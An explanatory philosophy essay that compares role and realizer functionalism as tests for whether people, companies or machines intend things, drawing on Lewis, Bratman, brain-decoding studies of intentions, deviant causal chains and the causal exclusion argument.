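# Role and realizer functionalism as criteria for attributing intentions to people and artificial systems

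## Two kinds of functionalism and what an intention does

Functionalism is a theory in the philosophy of mind about what makes something a mental state of a particular kind, such as a belief, a pain or an intention. According to functionalists, this depends on what usually causes the state and what it usually causes, not on what it is made of. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* compares mental states to mousetraps. A mousetrap can be a spring on a wooden board, a sheet of glue or a box, provided it catches mice. A diamond, by contrast, has to be carbon with a certain lattice structure, so a cubic zirconia of equal hardness and clarity is not a diamond. Functionalism has precursors in Aristotle and Hobbes, but philosophers worked it out in full only in the last third of the twentieth century, when they had the computer as a model.

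A functional role is the pattern of typical causes and effects that defines a kind of mental state. A realizer is the particular state that plays this role in a given creature or machine. Role functionalists hold that having an intention is having some state or other that plays the role, while realizer functionalists identify the intention with the state that plays it. The choice between these views makes little difference when comparing two ordinary human adults. It matters more when asking whether a company, a planning program or a language model can intend to do something, and whether its intention would be the same kind of state as a person's.

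Pain is the usual textbook example. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) gives a deliberately simple theory on which bodily injury tends to cause pain, and pain tends to cause the belief that something is wrong with the body, a desire for the state to end, anxiety, and, unless a stronger desire gets in the way, wincing or moaning. Suppose that the firing of certain nerve fibres, the C-fibres, plays this role in humans, while some quite different state may play it in an octopus. Philosophers call this multiple realizability, and in 1967 Hilary Putnam used it to argue against the identity theory, which holds that each kind of mental state is a kind of brain state. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* presents his argument, mammals, birds, reptiles and molluscs all seem able to feel pain, so the identity theorist, unlike the functionalist,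 has to find one physical-chemical kind that occurs in all of them exactly when they are in pain. Some philosophers now resist the argument, but if it failed, functionalism would lose only one line of support.

### Role and realizer

The same account applies to intentions. Suppose a man away from home has decided to fly back on Sunday. Very roughly, his intention is the state that his decision produced, that leads him to work out how to get to the airport, and that makes him leave for it when the time comes. Suppose also that a pattern of activity in his brain, N, plays this role. What is his intention?

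For a role functionalist it is the higher-level property of having some state or other that does this work. N is merely how he comes to have that property. For a realizer functionalist his intention is N, and the role serves as a description for picking N out, much as "whoever is chairing the meeting" picks out a particular person. With R for the intention role, the two views come to this:

- Role functionalism: to have the intention is to be in *some* state x such that x plays R.
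- Realizer functionalism: the intention is *the* state x such that x plays R, and to have it is to be in that state.

The realizer view has a short argument behind it, which comes from the philosopher David Lewis (1972), in *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications*. Applied to the traveller, it runs:

1. The intention is the occupant of role R (by the meaning of the word).
2. N is the occupant of role R (by physiology).
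3. Therefore the intention is N.

If both premises are true, the identity follows from them, and nobody has to posit it to make science simpler. David Armstrong had defended much the same position in 1968. As Peter Godfrey-Smith's *Materialism, Then and Now* (2020) summarizes it, we first understand mental states through their causal role, above all as causes of behaviour, and science then finds the neural states that play that role.

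Lewis (1994), in *Reduction of Mind*, thought the disagreement between role and realizer functionalists was partly about names. He accepted that everyone who has a given mental state shares a property, which he called being in that state. Role functionalists apply the state's name to this shared property, while Lewis kept it for the realizer. He thought they were wrong, because he held that a property this miscellaneous could not cause anything, but he called the mistake "superficial" and said he had no idea whether he was a functionalist himself. The choice of name still matters, because someone who says a machine has "the same mental state" as a person may mean the shared property or the realizer, and the claim can be true on one reading and false on the other.

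### Three versions of the realizer view

"The state that plays the role" is incomplete until someone adds where it plays it. Realizer functionalists can complete the phrase in three ways.

On the human-only version, "intention" names whatever state plays the intention role in human beings, so anything else has an intention only if it is in that same state. *Mad, Martian, but not mad Martian pain* (2004) presents the identity theory of pain as the view that to be in pain is to be in whatever state occupies the pain role for us.

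On the population version, the word "intention" names different states in different groups, as "the capital" names different cities in different countries. Lewis wrote such identities as "M-in-K = P", where the physical state P plays the role of the mental state M in things of kind K. Intention-in-humans might be a pattern of neural activity, and intention-in-some-kind-of-machine a pattern of electric charge. These are still identities between general types of state, as Ned Block points out in *The Canberra Plan Neglects Ground*, and not just between single mental and physical events.

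On the individual version, the word names whatever plays the role in a given individual. In a 1972 footnote, Lewis allowed that the identity might hold in general, for a species, or for a single person. Endicott, in *Multiple Realizability*, treats it as commonplace among functionalists that different physical properties can play the same role in different individuals.

To compare the versions, imagine a machine in which a pattern of electric charge does everything that N does in the traveller.

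| View | Does the machine have an intention? | Is it the same state as the traveller's? |
|---|---|---|
| Role functionalism | Yes | Yes, since each has some state that plays the role |
| Realizer, human-only | Only if it is in the state that plays the role in humans | Yes if it is; otherwise there is nothing to compare |
| Realizer, by population | Yes, if this pattern typically plays the role in the machine's population | No, unless one description covers both realizers |
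| Realizer, by individual | Yes | No, unless one description covers both realizers |

Because of the proviso about one description, even the human-only version might allow a computer to have intentions. Lewis imagined two mechanical calculators of the same design. When they add a column of figures, the amount carried goes into a register, and a switch selects which register that is. The carrying role has the same occupant in both machines, a state of the register that the switch selects, even if one machine uses register A and the other uses register B. Brains and computers might likewise have a common description at some level above cells and transistors.

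Realizer functionalism does not by itself require brain tissue. Lewis lists neural activity, currents and charges on a silicon chip, and the jangling of a vast collection of beer cans among the things that might occupy a mental role. We know enough to rule out the chip and the cans in humans, but this is a discovery about humans only. Lewis also thought there might soon be artificial intelligences in which states very unlike ours occupy the same roles. To exclude silicon, a realizer functionalist must also claim that the word "intention" names only the human realizer, and that the correct description of this realizer mentions something only brains have.

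Critics also object that realizer functionalism is chauvinistic, Block's word for a theory that denies mental states to other creatures merely because they differ from us in ways that ought not to matter. Much of functionalism's appeal lay in the claim that creatures whose states play the same role have literally the same mental states, and realizer functionalists give up that claim. The objection is serious against the human-only version, on which a Martian or a machine with the wrong internal makeup would intend nothing, however it planned and acted. It is much milder against the population and individual versions, on which the machine does intend to do things and only the state that counts as its intention differs from ours. A realizer functionalist can add that the machine and the traveller still share the attribute of *having* an intention. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy,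 many functionalists think this is not enough and therefore prefer role functionalism, while others keep the realizer view because it seems to offer an easier account of how mental states cause behaviour.

### The work of an intention

A role made up only of decision, preparation and departure leaves out much of what an intention does. The standard fuller account is the planning theory of the philosopher Michael Bratman (1987). Many earlier philosophers started from intentional action and explained it by the agent's desires and beliefs, which left intention with no role of its own. Bratman started from intentions about the future and asked why people form them instead of waiting to decide when the time comes. He answered that deliberation takes time, so it helps to do some of it in advance, and that people have to coordinate with others and with themselves at later times.

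The Sunday flight is an example from Bratman, in *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992). In the course of it his intention does five things:

1. It settles deliberation. Once he has decided on Sunday he stops weighing whether to go then, and his wife can plan to meet him when he arrives.
2. It poses the problem of finding means. He has to get from the hotel to the airport somehow. A plan is usually incomplete at first, and he must fill it in before it is too late to carry it out.
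3. It filters out incompatible options. The afternoon limousine would get him there, but he also plans to see an old friend that afternoon, so the limousine is out. A cab or a bus after the meeting is still possible, and only between these does he weigh speed and convenience against cost.
4. It resists reconsideration. He does not reopen the question of Sunday without some relevant change in what he believes or wants, and often not even then.
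5. It controls his conduct when the time comes. If he plans to take a cab at six and sees that it is six, he will normally at least try to take one.

Resistance to reconsideration comes in degrees. Bratman has to reconsider his intention to fly on Sunday if he learns that he cannot, but he has no cause to if he learns of one more reason to fly that day. Other cases fall in between. Suppose someone has chosen the theatre over a piano concert and arrives to find that the tickets cost more than expected, though they can still afford them. Had they known this earlier, they might have chosen the concert. But reconsidering takes time, and other plans may already depend on going to the theatre, so it can be reasonable to go in even though reconsidering would have changed their mind.

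An observer can test for this. An agent that works out the best act anew at every moment will switch as soon as another act seems better, while an agent with an intention will often carry on for a while. It also doesn't have to think about whether to reconsider. Bratman holds that people mostly settle this by habit, and that anyone who regularly deliberated about it would get hopelessly tangled up.

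A functionalist who borrows this account has to adapt it slightly. Bratman describes intention through a network of "regularities and norms". One norm is that a person's plans should be consistent with each other and with what the person believes. Another is that the person should work out in good time how to carry them out. Yaffe (2022), in *What is an intention?*, likewise presents obedience to such norms as central to the view now dominant among philosophers. But a functional role consists of causes and effects, and a norm is neither. The role can instead include a tendency to comply with the norms, which allows for lapses. Someone who absent-mindedly books two dinners for the same evening still intends to go to both. For Lewis, a state that plays its role imperfectly may deserve the name well enough, but if nothing comes close to playing the role, the name refers to nothing. He took the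 boundary between these cases to be vague. A machine with a state that does three of Bratman's five jobs may well fall on that boundary, so whether it "really" intends may have no determinate answer.

In *The Desire-Belief Account of Intention Explains Everything*, Sinhababu defends the older view that an intention is a pair of a desire and a belief, not a distinct state. He addresses the facts that Bratman used against that view: intentions control conduct, have inertia and feed into further reasoning. A functionalist can treat much of this dispute as one about what plays the role. If a desire and a belief together do the five jobs, they realize the intention. *Plans, Planning, and Intention* (2026) challenges the role itself. It includes an argument from reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from the outcomes of their choices, against the claim that forming an intention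 ends deliberation.

### Desire, prediction and aboutness

Intentions and desires both move a person to act, as the Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* points out, but only intentions filter out other intentions that are incompatible with them. In *Two Faces of Intention*, Bratman (1984) wants to play basketball today and also wants to finish a paper today, but knows he cannot do both. He can rationally have both desires, but it would be irrational to intend both, because the two intentions could not belong to one plan that he believes possible. Even a strong desire can also leave open whether he will act on it, and until that is settled he has no reason to plan the details, such as by looking up bus times.

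Prediction is harder to separate from intention, because people often express both in the same words, such as "I'll be there at six." In Bratman's example, he plans to stop at a bookstore on the way home but knows that he tends to go into "automatic pilot" once he is on his bicycle. If he thought about it, he would not believe that he will stop, yet he still plans to. So on his view one can intend without predicting. One can also predict without intending, as when a passenger expects to be sick on the ferry. Marušić and Schwenkler, in *Intending is Believing*, disagree about cases like the bookstore. For them an intention is a belief that one will do something, provided that one holds the belief on the basis of practical reasoning, that is, reasoning about what to do. This condition excludes forecasts, such as a person's inference from past evenings that they will probably have a third drink,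 which neither Bratman nor his opponents would count as an intention.

Intending to do something also differs from doing it intentionally. Bratman imagines playing two video games at once, one with each hand, and trying to hit a target in each. He knows that the games are linked so that he can hit either target but not both. He hits the first target through skill, in just the way he was trying to, so he hits it intentionally. If he also intended to hit it, then by symmetry he intended to hit the second, and so intended two things he knew to be incompatible. That would be irrational, but trying both games is not, so Bratman concludes that he intended neither hit, and perhaps only intended to try for each. His argument implies that proving an agent did something intentionally does not prove that it intended to do exactly that.

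"Intentionality" is a broader term than "intention". Philosophers use it to mean aboutness, the way a thought or belief represents something beyond itself. The belief that it is raining has intentionality because it is about the rain. Desires, fears and intentions have it too, so a system could have many states with intentionality but no intentions. For example, evidence that a machine represents an airport does not show that it plans to go there.

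### How much to put into the role

Bratman's five jobs are one possible role specification, a list of the causes and effects that define a state. Functionalists disagree about where such a list should come from. Analytic functionalists draw it from common sense. Lewis proposed collecting all the platitudes about how mental states, stimuli and behaviour are related, so long as everyone knows them and knows that everyone else does. Psychofunctionalists draw it from scientific psychology, so their list can include facts that only experiments reveal and leave out states that seem familiar but lack scientific evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives buyer's regret as a possible example of such a state.

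Bratman's list is closer to common sense. Few travellers could recite it, but most would recognise it after some questioning, and a generous definition of common knowledge includes what people can recognise in this way.

The choice of a list is independent of the choice between role and realizer functionalism. For example, the owner of a coffee machine sets its timer at night, and it brews at seven in the morning. On a very coarse list, an intention is any stored state that brings about an action at a later time. The role view then implies that the machine has an intention, and the individual version of the realizer view identifies that intention with the timer setting. On Bratman's list, the machine has no intention on either view. The timer setting does not prompt the machine to work out means to an end, and it does not rule out conflicting plans. Since nothing in the machine plays the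 role, the machine lacks the property of having such a state, which the role view requires, and there is no state that the realizer view could identify as the intention.

A more detailed list of what intentions do excludes more systems. Suppose psychologists found that human intentions fade at a certain rate when nobody rehearses them and revive at a reminder, and added this to the definition. A planning program with perfect memory would then have no intentions, even if it did all five of Bratman's jobs better than any person. Both role and realizer functionalism would exclude it because its intentions don't fade, regardless of whether it runs on silicon.

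Detailed scientific specifications thus also face the charge of chauvinism. Some psychofunctionalists think it right that only creatures with a psychology like ours should share our mental states. That seems more defensible for a science of human memory than for a test of who can intend, where the fading looks like an accident of human memory. A second objection is that a list which strays far from common sense no longer describes the mental states it was meant to define. Critics of functionalism make the opposite complaint about coarse lists, which they say let in systems with no mind at all.

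### Four questions for any candidate

Asking whether a traveller, a company or a language model intends to do something involves several questions, which can have different answers.

- Is there an intention on each view? This depends first on the role specification, and then, for a realizer functionalist, on whether the word names the human realizer, the realizer in a population or the realizer in the individual.
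- Is it the same state that a person has? A role functionalist will answer yes whenever something plays the role. A realizer functionalist has to compare the two realizers, at some chosen level of description.
- Does it cause the action? An agent might have a state that looks like an intention, such as a written plan, and act for unrelated reasons.
- What evidence bears on the matter? To find out whether anything plays the role, an observer can change the circumstances: close off the expected route, offer something that conflicts with the plan, or make an alternative slightly more attractive, and see whether the agent finds another means, turns the offer down and keeps to its course. Tests of this kind leave open which state is responsible. To identify the realizer, someone has to look inside the system, alter the suspected state and check whether the action changes with it.

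## A person who intends to catch a morning train

On Monday evening Ruth studies the timetable and decides to catch the 7:40 train the next morning. She sets an alarm, looks up the platform and turns down a friend who wants to meet for breakfast. At 7:10 on Tuesday she sees from the kitchen clock that it is time to go, and leaves for the station. Role and realizer functionalists agree that she intended to catch the train, so her case shows how each side reaches that verdict and what each takes her intention to be.

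### A small theory of the intention

The standard method comes from Lewis, who built on a technique of the philosopher Frank Ramsey. It begins with a theory. Here four statements, covering part of Bratman's list, will do:

1. Studying the timetable typically leads to a decision to catch the 7:40, and this decision causes an intention to catch it.
2. The intention typically leads the person to set an alarm, look up the platform and decline invitations that clash with the trip.
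3. A clock in plain view that shows 7:10 typically causes the belief that it is time to leave.
4. The intention and the belief together typically cause the person to leave for the station.

Because of the word "typically", the theory can be true of Ruth even if she once forgets to look up a platform.

The mental terms "decision", "intention" and "belief" are what Lewis calls T-terms, for "theoretical", because the theory introduces them. The other words, such as "alarm", "station" and "causes", are O-terms, which people understood beforehand. Three steps lead from the theory to its Ramsey sentence.

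The first step is to join the four statements with "and" into one long sentence, abbreviated T[d, i, b], where d, i and b name the decision, the intention and the belief.

**Step 2** is to replace the three names with the variables x, y and z, which gives T[x, y, z]: "Studying the timetable typically leads to x, and x causes y; y typically leads the person to set an alarm, look up the platform and decline clashing invitations; a clock that shows 7:10 typically causes z; and y and z together typically cause the person to leave for the station."

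**Step 3.** Put "there are states x, y and z such that" in front:

∃x ∃y ∃z T[x, y, z]

This is the Ramsey sentence. It contains no mental terms, but it implies everything the original theory did about timetables, clocks and departures.

The method defines all three states at once, which removes a difficulty that defeated behaviourists' attempts to define each mental state by behaviour alone. Ruth's intention won't make her leave at 7:10 if she thinks the clock is an hour fast, so a definition of the intention has to mention her beliefs. A definition of the belief has to mention her intentions, since someone with no train to catch can see the same clock and stay at the table. Defining the states one at a time would therefore be circular. The Ramsey sentence avoids this by describing the whole pattern, so that we can check whether any three states fit it.

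Lewis treats belief as a single state that relates people to propositions, much as temperature in centigrade relates objects to numbers. A full theory could treat intending the same way, with statements that hold for anything a person might intend, so it would not need a separate statement for each train.

### Two definitions from one theory

Lewis explains the next step with a detective story. A detective tells the guests in a country house that X, Y and Z conspired to murder Mr. Body, that Y set a time bomb in the attic, that X met Z in the billiard room, and so on. The guests have never heard these names and know only what the story tells them. If they learn that the story is true of Plum, Peacock and Mustard, in that order, and of no other three people, they must conclude that X is Plum, Y is Peacock and Z is Mustard. In Lewis's terms, these three realize the theory. He holds that words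 for mental states work like the detective's names.

Both kinds of functionalist can use the theory T, but they use it to define different things.

| | Role definition | Realizer definition |
|---|---|---|
| What it defines | Having the intention | The intention itself |
| Formula | S intends to catch the train =df ∃x ∃y ∃z (T[x, y, z] ∧ S is in y) | ⟨d, i, b⟩ =df ι⟨x, y, z⟩ T[x, y, z] |
| In words | S is in some state that stands where "intention" stood in the theory | The decision, the intention and the belief are the only three states that fit the theory, in that order |

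The symbols mean the following:

- S is any person, and T describes how states typically work in that person.
- =df means "is by definition".
- ∃x means "there is at least one x such that".
- ∧ means "and".
- ⟨ ⟩ encloses a list whose order matters.
- ι, the Greek letter iota, means "the one and only".

The role definition needs the clause "S is in y" because T describes what states typically do, so T can be true of Ruth's brain even in a week when she has no plans to travel. A realizer functionalist adds a similar condition, that S has the intention if and only if S is in state i.

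Suppose neuroscientists find three states of Ruth's brain, D, N and B, for which T[D, N, B] is true, and no other three states fit. On Monday night she is in N. By the role definition, she intends to catch the train because she is in some state that fits, namely N. By the realizer definition, the intention is N, so she also intends to catch it.

As with the man flying home, realizer functionalists hold that the intention is N, while role functionalists hold that it is the property of being in some state that fits the role. In *An Argument for the Identity Theory*, Lewis (1966) insisted on distinguishing the two, using his socks as a comparison. His socks were blue, but calling something blue says something different about it from calling it the colour of Lewis's socks.

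The two formulas give different answers about whether Ruth has an intention if two sets of states in her brain fit the theory equally well. The formula with "there is at least one" is still satisfied, but the formula with "the one and only" is not. Lewis compares a name in such a case to the phrase "the moon of Mars", which picks out nothing because Mars has two moons. Read strictly, his definition therefore implies that Ruth has no intention. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, functionalists usually avoid such cases by requiring that only one set of states fit the theory in each individual. Whether brains meet that requirement is an empirical matter.

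### Lewis's argument, premise by premise

Lewis illustrated his argument with a combination lock on a bicycle chain. Anyone who understands the word "unlocked" knows that setting the combination typically causes the lock to be unlocked, and that an unlocked lock typically opens when someone gently pulls it. Taking such a lock apart reveals a row of slotted discs. Setting the combination lines up the slots, which lets the lock open when pulled. So in locks of this kind, being unlocked *is* having the slots lined up. Lewis's argument about the flight home has the same form, and it also applies to Ruth if R is the role that T gives the intention. The argument's two premises need different kinds of support.

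**The intention is the occupant of R.** This premise is about the meaning of a word, so physiology cannot establish it. Lewis acknowledged that he had not tested it. His evidence was that common-sense statements about the mind sound true by definition. Someone who claimed to intend to catch a train, but had no tendency to act on it under any circumstances, would seem not to understand the word "intend". He also argued that the premise solves a puzzle about explanation. "She left because she intended to catch the 7:40 and believed it was time to go" mentions no law of nature, although many philosophers thought that a causal explanation needs one. If T defines the words, the explanation already implies a law, since Ruth cannot have such an intention unless some state of her is connected with behaviour as statement 4 describes.

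A role functionalist can accept all this evidence and still reject the premise. The evidence supports a connection between the word "intention" and the role R, but it does not settle whether the word names the state that occupies R or the property of having such a state. Lewis's argument therefore works against a dualist, who thinks the intention is something non-physical, but it gives a role functionalist little reason to adopt realizer functionalism.

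**N is the occupant of R.** In 1966 Lewis could not identify a particular brain state, so he argued from a general hypothesis that physical events have purely physical explanations, so far as they have any. Ruth's walking through the door is a physical event, and her intention is by definition among its typical causes. If explaining a physical event never requires anything non-physical, the state that moves her must be physical, and Lewis knew of no physical states except neural ones that could plausibly fill that role. He made this argument only for experiences, and his 1972 paper extended the method to mental states in general.

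A dualist might answer that a non-physical intention always accompanies N, by a law of nature, so there is equal reason to call that intention the cause. Lewis replied that this would at best give Ruth two intentions, a physical one and a non-physical duplicate, which isn't what the dualist wanted.

The 1972 paper describes two ways to establish a particular identity. Physiologists could show that the three states D, N and B fit the theory, which is the claim T[D, N, B]. The identity follows from that claim together with the theory itself, which Lewis took to imply that only one set of states fits. Alternatively, they could show directly that D, N and B are the only set of states that fits, and the identity would then follow from the definition alone. In both cases the evidence has to be causal, because T consists almost entirely of claims about what leads to what.

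### Reading intentions from brain scans

Researchers have come closest to finding N by decoding intentions from brain scans. They usually use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures neural activity indirectly through changes in blood oxygen, and train a program called a classifier to learn which patterns of activity go with which intention.

In *Reading Hidden Intentions in the Human Brain*, Haynes, Sakai and colleagues (2007) scanned eight people. When the word "select" appeared, each person silently chose to add or subtract. After a delay of 2.7 to 10.8 seconds, two numbers appeared, followed two seconds later by four possible answers, including the correct sum and difference. Each person's button press showed which task they had chosen. The answers appeared in random positions, so nobody could prepare a finger movement during the delay and the classifier could not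 succeed by detecting one.

The researchers moved a small imaginary sphere through the brain and, at each position, trained the classifier on part of the data and tested it on the rest. In the medial prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain near the midline, the classifier identified the chosen task during the delay with 71% accuracy (chance was 50%). Overall activity there was the same for both intentions, so the classifier was relying on the finer pattern of activity.

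The 71% is the highest accuracy from a search over many places in the brain. In teaching slides, Haynes (2014) explains that such a search mainly shows that a place contains information, and that measuring how much would require another dataset. The classifier could also output only "add" or "subtract", and would have done so even for a person who had no intention at all. Its success therefore does not by itself provide a test of whether someone intends something.

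Ruth's intention has to last all night, while she cooks, reads and sleeps. According to *Strategic offloading of delayed intentions into the external environment*, it is an open question how far the processes behind delays of a few seconds overlap with those behind delays of hours or days. Some experiments do keep people busy during the delay, as Ruth is during her evening. In *Encoding of Prospective Tasks in the Human Prefrontal Cortex*, Momennejad and Haynes (2013) had 23 people remember the same future tasks over delays that were either empty or filled with other work. One region towards the front and side of the prefrontal cortex encoded the intention in both conditions. A region near the midline at the front encoded it during busy delays, and several regions further back did so during empty ones.

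People may also change how they remember an intention from one moment to the next. In *Cognitive Flexibility Improves Memory for Delayed Intentions* (Koslov, Mukerji and colleagues, 2019), people watched for a particular face or scene while searching displays of arrows. They could hold the picture in working memory and keep checking for it, or leave it in long-term memory and rely on its reappearance to remind them. Checking takes effort and slows the search. In a pilot study with 20 people, having a picture to watch for slowed each response by about 0.13 seconds when the search was easy but only 0.03 seconds when it was hard, which suggests that people checked less when they were busier. They spotted the picture 71% of the time in the easy condition and 65% in the hard one, a difference that was not statistically significant. The main experiments, with 78 people, 28 of them in a scanner,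 also found that people shifted between the two strategies as the search became easier or harder.

This affects where to look for N. While Ruth sleeps, her plan may exist only as a long-term memory, perhaps stored in the strength of connections between neurons rather than in ongoing activity. A classifier that reads activity could then miss it, though she would still intend to catch the train.

### If storage and execution use different regions

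Once people in the addition and subtraction experiment began to calculate, the classifier could identify the task no better than chance from the region that had carried the intention during the delay. It could now identify the task from a region further back, which had been uninformative until then. Haynes told Live Science (*Scientists Can Know Your Intentions*) that a stored intention has to be "copied to a different region to be executed". *Effects of cue focality on the neural mechanisms of prospective memory*, a 2016 meta-analysis by Cona, Bisiacchi and colleagues, also found that some regions are more active while people maintain an intention and others when they retrieve it.

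Two brain states can differ even when they occur in the same region. *Current and future goals are represented in opposite patterns in object-selective cortex* reports an experiment in which 24 people had to search for one of three kinds of object now and another later. During the first search, both targets could be decoded from the same region, but the pattern for a kind of object needed later was roughly the reverse of its pattern when it was needed now. A search target is not a whole plan, but the result shows that finding an intention in the same region throughout would not prove that it was one unchanging state.

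Other results suggest a stable code. Wisniewski (2018), in *Context-Dependence and Context-Invariance in the Neural Coding of Intentional Action*, recommends training a classifier in one situation and testing it in another. If it still works, the two situations share a code. Only six of the eleven studies in his survey, which had 15 to 44 people each, ran this test. Five found a shared code in at least some regions and one did not. *Similar coding of freely chosen and externally cued intentions*, one of the five, found that a network of frontal and parietal regions represents an intention in much the same way whether people choose it themselves or receive it as an instruction. If that extends to travel plans, Ruth's brain would store her intention to take the 7:40 similarly if her employer had told her to take it.

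The evidence for a handover is weaker than it looks. A classifier that performs at chance on eight people may have missed information that was there. Activity in the region that revealed the task during calculation may have reflected the calculating itself, or the preparation of a button press, which Haynes and colleagues could not separate from the intention at that stage. The question is still open. In *Decoding Parametric Grip‐Force Anticipation From fMRI Data*, Caccialupi, Schmidt and colleagues (2025) had people hold one of four intended grip strengths in mind for nine seconds, because it was unclear how the brain first represents such an intention and then turns it into a command to the muscles.

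Suppose, though, that one brain state stores Ruth's plan overnight and another takes her to the station. Then neither state fits T[x, y, z] alone, because the theory uses the same variable, y, for what the decision causes and for what sends her out of the door. The role definition has this problem too, since it also requires a single y. But the role functionalist can easily repair it by requiring only that at each moment Ruth be in *some* state that is performing its part of the causal role. Her intention is the property of being in such a state, and she keeps this property when one state replaces the other, just as a meeting can stay chaired while one person hands over to another.

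A realizer functionalist has three possible replies, and each has a cost.

- **The intention is one large state** of a whole network, and the regional patterns are stages of it. This fits the evidence for a shared code. But there must be a description of the network under which Ruth is in the same state on Monday night and on Tuesday morning. "Either the storage pattern or the execution pattern" won't do for anyone who follows Lewis, who denied that so miscellaneous a property could cause anything.
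- **There are two intentions**, one that stores the plan and one that carries it out. Then the intention that Ruth formed on Monday did not take her to the station itself. It produced a successor that did, although people would ordinarily say that she did what she had intended all along.
- **The name changes its reference over time**, as "the capital of Brazil" meant Rio de Janeiro in 1950 and Brasília in 1970. Lewis already allowed the realizer to differ between people, so this is a small extension. But if the realizer also changes whenever Ruth gets busy, her intention becomes a different state when she starts cooking dinner and perhaps another when she sits down to eat.

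The first reply looks the most promising because it treats Ruth's intention as a single state and can be tested. Scientists would have to find a code that lasts from her decision to her departure, and none of these studies has followed one intention for that long.

### What decoding leaves out

Even perfect decoding would not show that N plays the role, because the role consists of causes and effects and a classifier finds only correlations. A stranger who read the message in which Ruth turned down breakfast could predict fairly well that she will leave home early, but her intention causes both the message and the departure; the message does not cause her to leave. A pattern of brain activity could be related to her departure in the same way.

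In the experiment with addition and subtraction, several states would have accompanied the intention to add, and any of them would let a classifier succeed. People probably expected to add, and some may have repeated the word "add" to themselves. Haynes and colleagues point out that medial frontal cortex is also active when people reflect on their own mental states, so the pattern there might belong to a thought *about* the intention.

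To find out what a brain region contributes, researchers have to look at what happens when something changes it. *The role of rostral prefrontal cortex in prospective memory* links damage at the very front of the brain to difficulty in remembering to act at a set time. This is causal evidence, but the damage might destroy either the intention itself or only whatever brings it to mind at the right moment. The study could not show which way of remembering had failed. It cites research in which healthy people noted when an intention came back to them in daily life. A chance event had reminded them 67% of the time, the intention had simply popped up 24% of the time, and they had deliberately thought about their plans only 9% of the time. *Beta-Band Stimulation of Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortex Through tACS Alters Mental Time Travel* reports that a weak alternating current over the prefrontal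 cortex also alters people's memory for things they have to do. But a change in memory for intentions in general does not identify which state is a particular intention.

A more direct test would change the pattern for one intention into the pattern for another. Suppose someone has chosen to add, and an experimenter replaces the "add" pattern with the "subtract" pattern during the delay. If the person then subtracts without feeling that anything has gone wrong, that would be good evidence that the pattern controls what the person does. The experimenter would still have to check the rest of the role, such as whether the pattern leads the person to prepare and to turn down conflicting tasks. Showing that N causes the action would not settle whether the role functionalist's higher-level property also causes it, which is the subject of the causal exclusion argument.

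## Whether the traveller's intention causes the trip

Suppose that on Monday Ruth decides to catch the 7:40 train on Tuesday. On Tuesday she forgets the plan and leaves for the station at 7:10 only because her sister is arriving on another train. She leaves when she would have left to catch the 7:40, but her intention to catch it does not cause her to leave. Saying that someone acted on an intention is a claim about causes, so a criterion for attributing intentional action to a person or a machine has to cover causes too.

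The philosopher Donald Davidson gave this idea its standard form. He held that a person acts with a certain intention if attitudes and beliefs that make sense of the action cause it in the right way. Philosophers have found it hard to say what the right way is.

### The right kind of route

Davidson's example is a climber holding a partner on a rope. She wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and suddenly realizes that letting go would achieve this. The thought unnerves her so much that her grip loosens and her partner falls. As the philosopher Brewer points out, this would not have happened without her belief and desire, which also gave her a reason to let go, but she did not let go for that reason. Philosophers call this a deviant causal chain, in which a fitting mental state causes a fitting result, but in a way that stops us from calling the result intentional.

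Davidson described the climber's case in terms of beliefs and desires. Keil argues in *What Do Deviant Causal Chains Deviate From?* that replacing these with an intention does not solve the problem, because the climber might decide to let go at once and then lose control of her hands out of horror at her decision. So the problem also affects anyone who follows Bratman in treating intentions as distinct states.

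A causal chain can also depart from the agent's plan after the agent has acted. In another example Keil discusses, an inexperienced gunman shoots at a man and misses, but the shot startles a herd of wild pigs, which trample the man to death. The gunman fired intentionally, whereas the climber's slip was not an action. Something similar could happen to Ruth if the 7:40 changed platforms without her noticing and a crowd swept her aboard it as she walked to the old platform. Her intention would have caused her to board the train, but she would not have caught it intentionally.

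One proposed remedy is to require that things go as the agent planned. But every course of events departs a little from the plan, and plans leave out most of the details, so this would also rule out ordinary successes. Another is to use neuroscience to identify the normal route from intention to movement. Keil doubts that this could work, because in his view deviant chains differ from normal ones only by our standards, just as a medicine's side effects differ from its main effect only in that nobody wants them. He sides with Davidson, who thought it hopeless to specify the right route in general.

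In practice, a functionalist can do a little better by checking how the agent responds to changes, since controlling conduct is one of the five jobs on Bratman's list. Ruth would have walked to the new platform if she had noticed it, whereas the climber's grip would have loosened even if her partner had found a ledge a moment earlier. This test is useful but not a definition, because an agent may steer most of the way and be swept along for the last few metres.

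### The exclusion argument

Role and realizer functionalists both need some account of the right route, so deviant chains do not favour either side. The causal exclusion argument does. Its best-known defender is the philosopher Jaegwon Kim, and its target is any view on which mental properties depend on physical ones without being identical to them. Suppose that Ruth leaves for the station in the ordinary way, and that N is the brain state that plays the intention role in her. The argument then runs:

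1. N, given the rest of her body and her surroundings, was enough to make her legs carry her out of the house.
2. The role property, that of being in some state or other that plays the intention role, is distinct from N.
3. Nothing caused the movement twice over, so if N was enough to cause it, nothing distinct from N caused it as well.
4. Therefore the role property did not cause the movement.

Physiology supports the first premise, since each step in a muscle's contraction seems to have a physical cause. Role functionalists themselves insist on the second, because a machine could have the role property without being in N. The third applies the principle that no event has more than one sufficient cause, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and the Causal Exclusion Problem* calls the causal exclusion principle. Many versions of the principle make an exception for cases like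 two assassins who happen to shoot the same victim at the same moment, but few people would say that every walk to the station has two independent causes in this way.

Realizer functionalists avoid this problem because they identify the intention with N. They can accept the whole argument, including its conclusion about the role property, since they don't take that property to be the intention. This is the main reason for thinking that they can more easily explain how the mind moves the body.

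A role functionalist might reply that Ruth's having the role property on Tuesday morning consists in her being in N, so both have the same effects. Kim accepted a principle of this kind, which Bliss and Fernández quote in *Causal Inheritance and Second-Order Properties*. Under this principle, an instance of a second-order property has the causal powers of its realizer, or a subset of them. But this may not be enough, because an instance of a property can cause something without the property being causally relevant, as Yates (2012) argues in *Functionalism and the Metaphysics of Causal Exclusion*. If a red brick breaks a window, an instance of redness is present at the impact, but the colour has nothing to do with the breakage. The encyclopedia article *Mental Causation* calls the corresponding worry about minds type epiphenomenalism, the thesis that events never cause anything in virtue of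 being mental.

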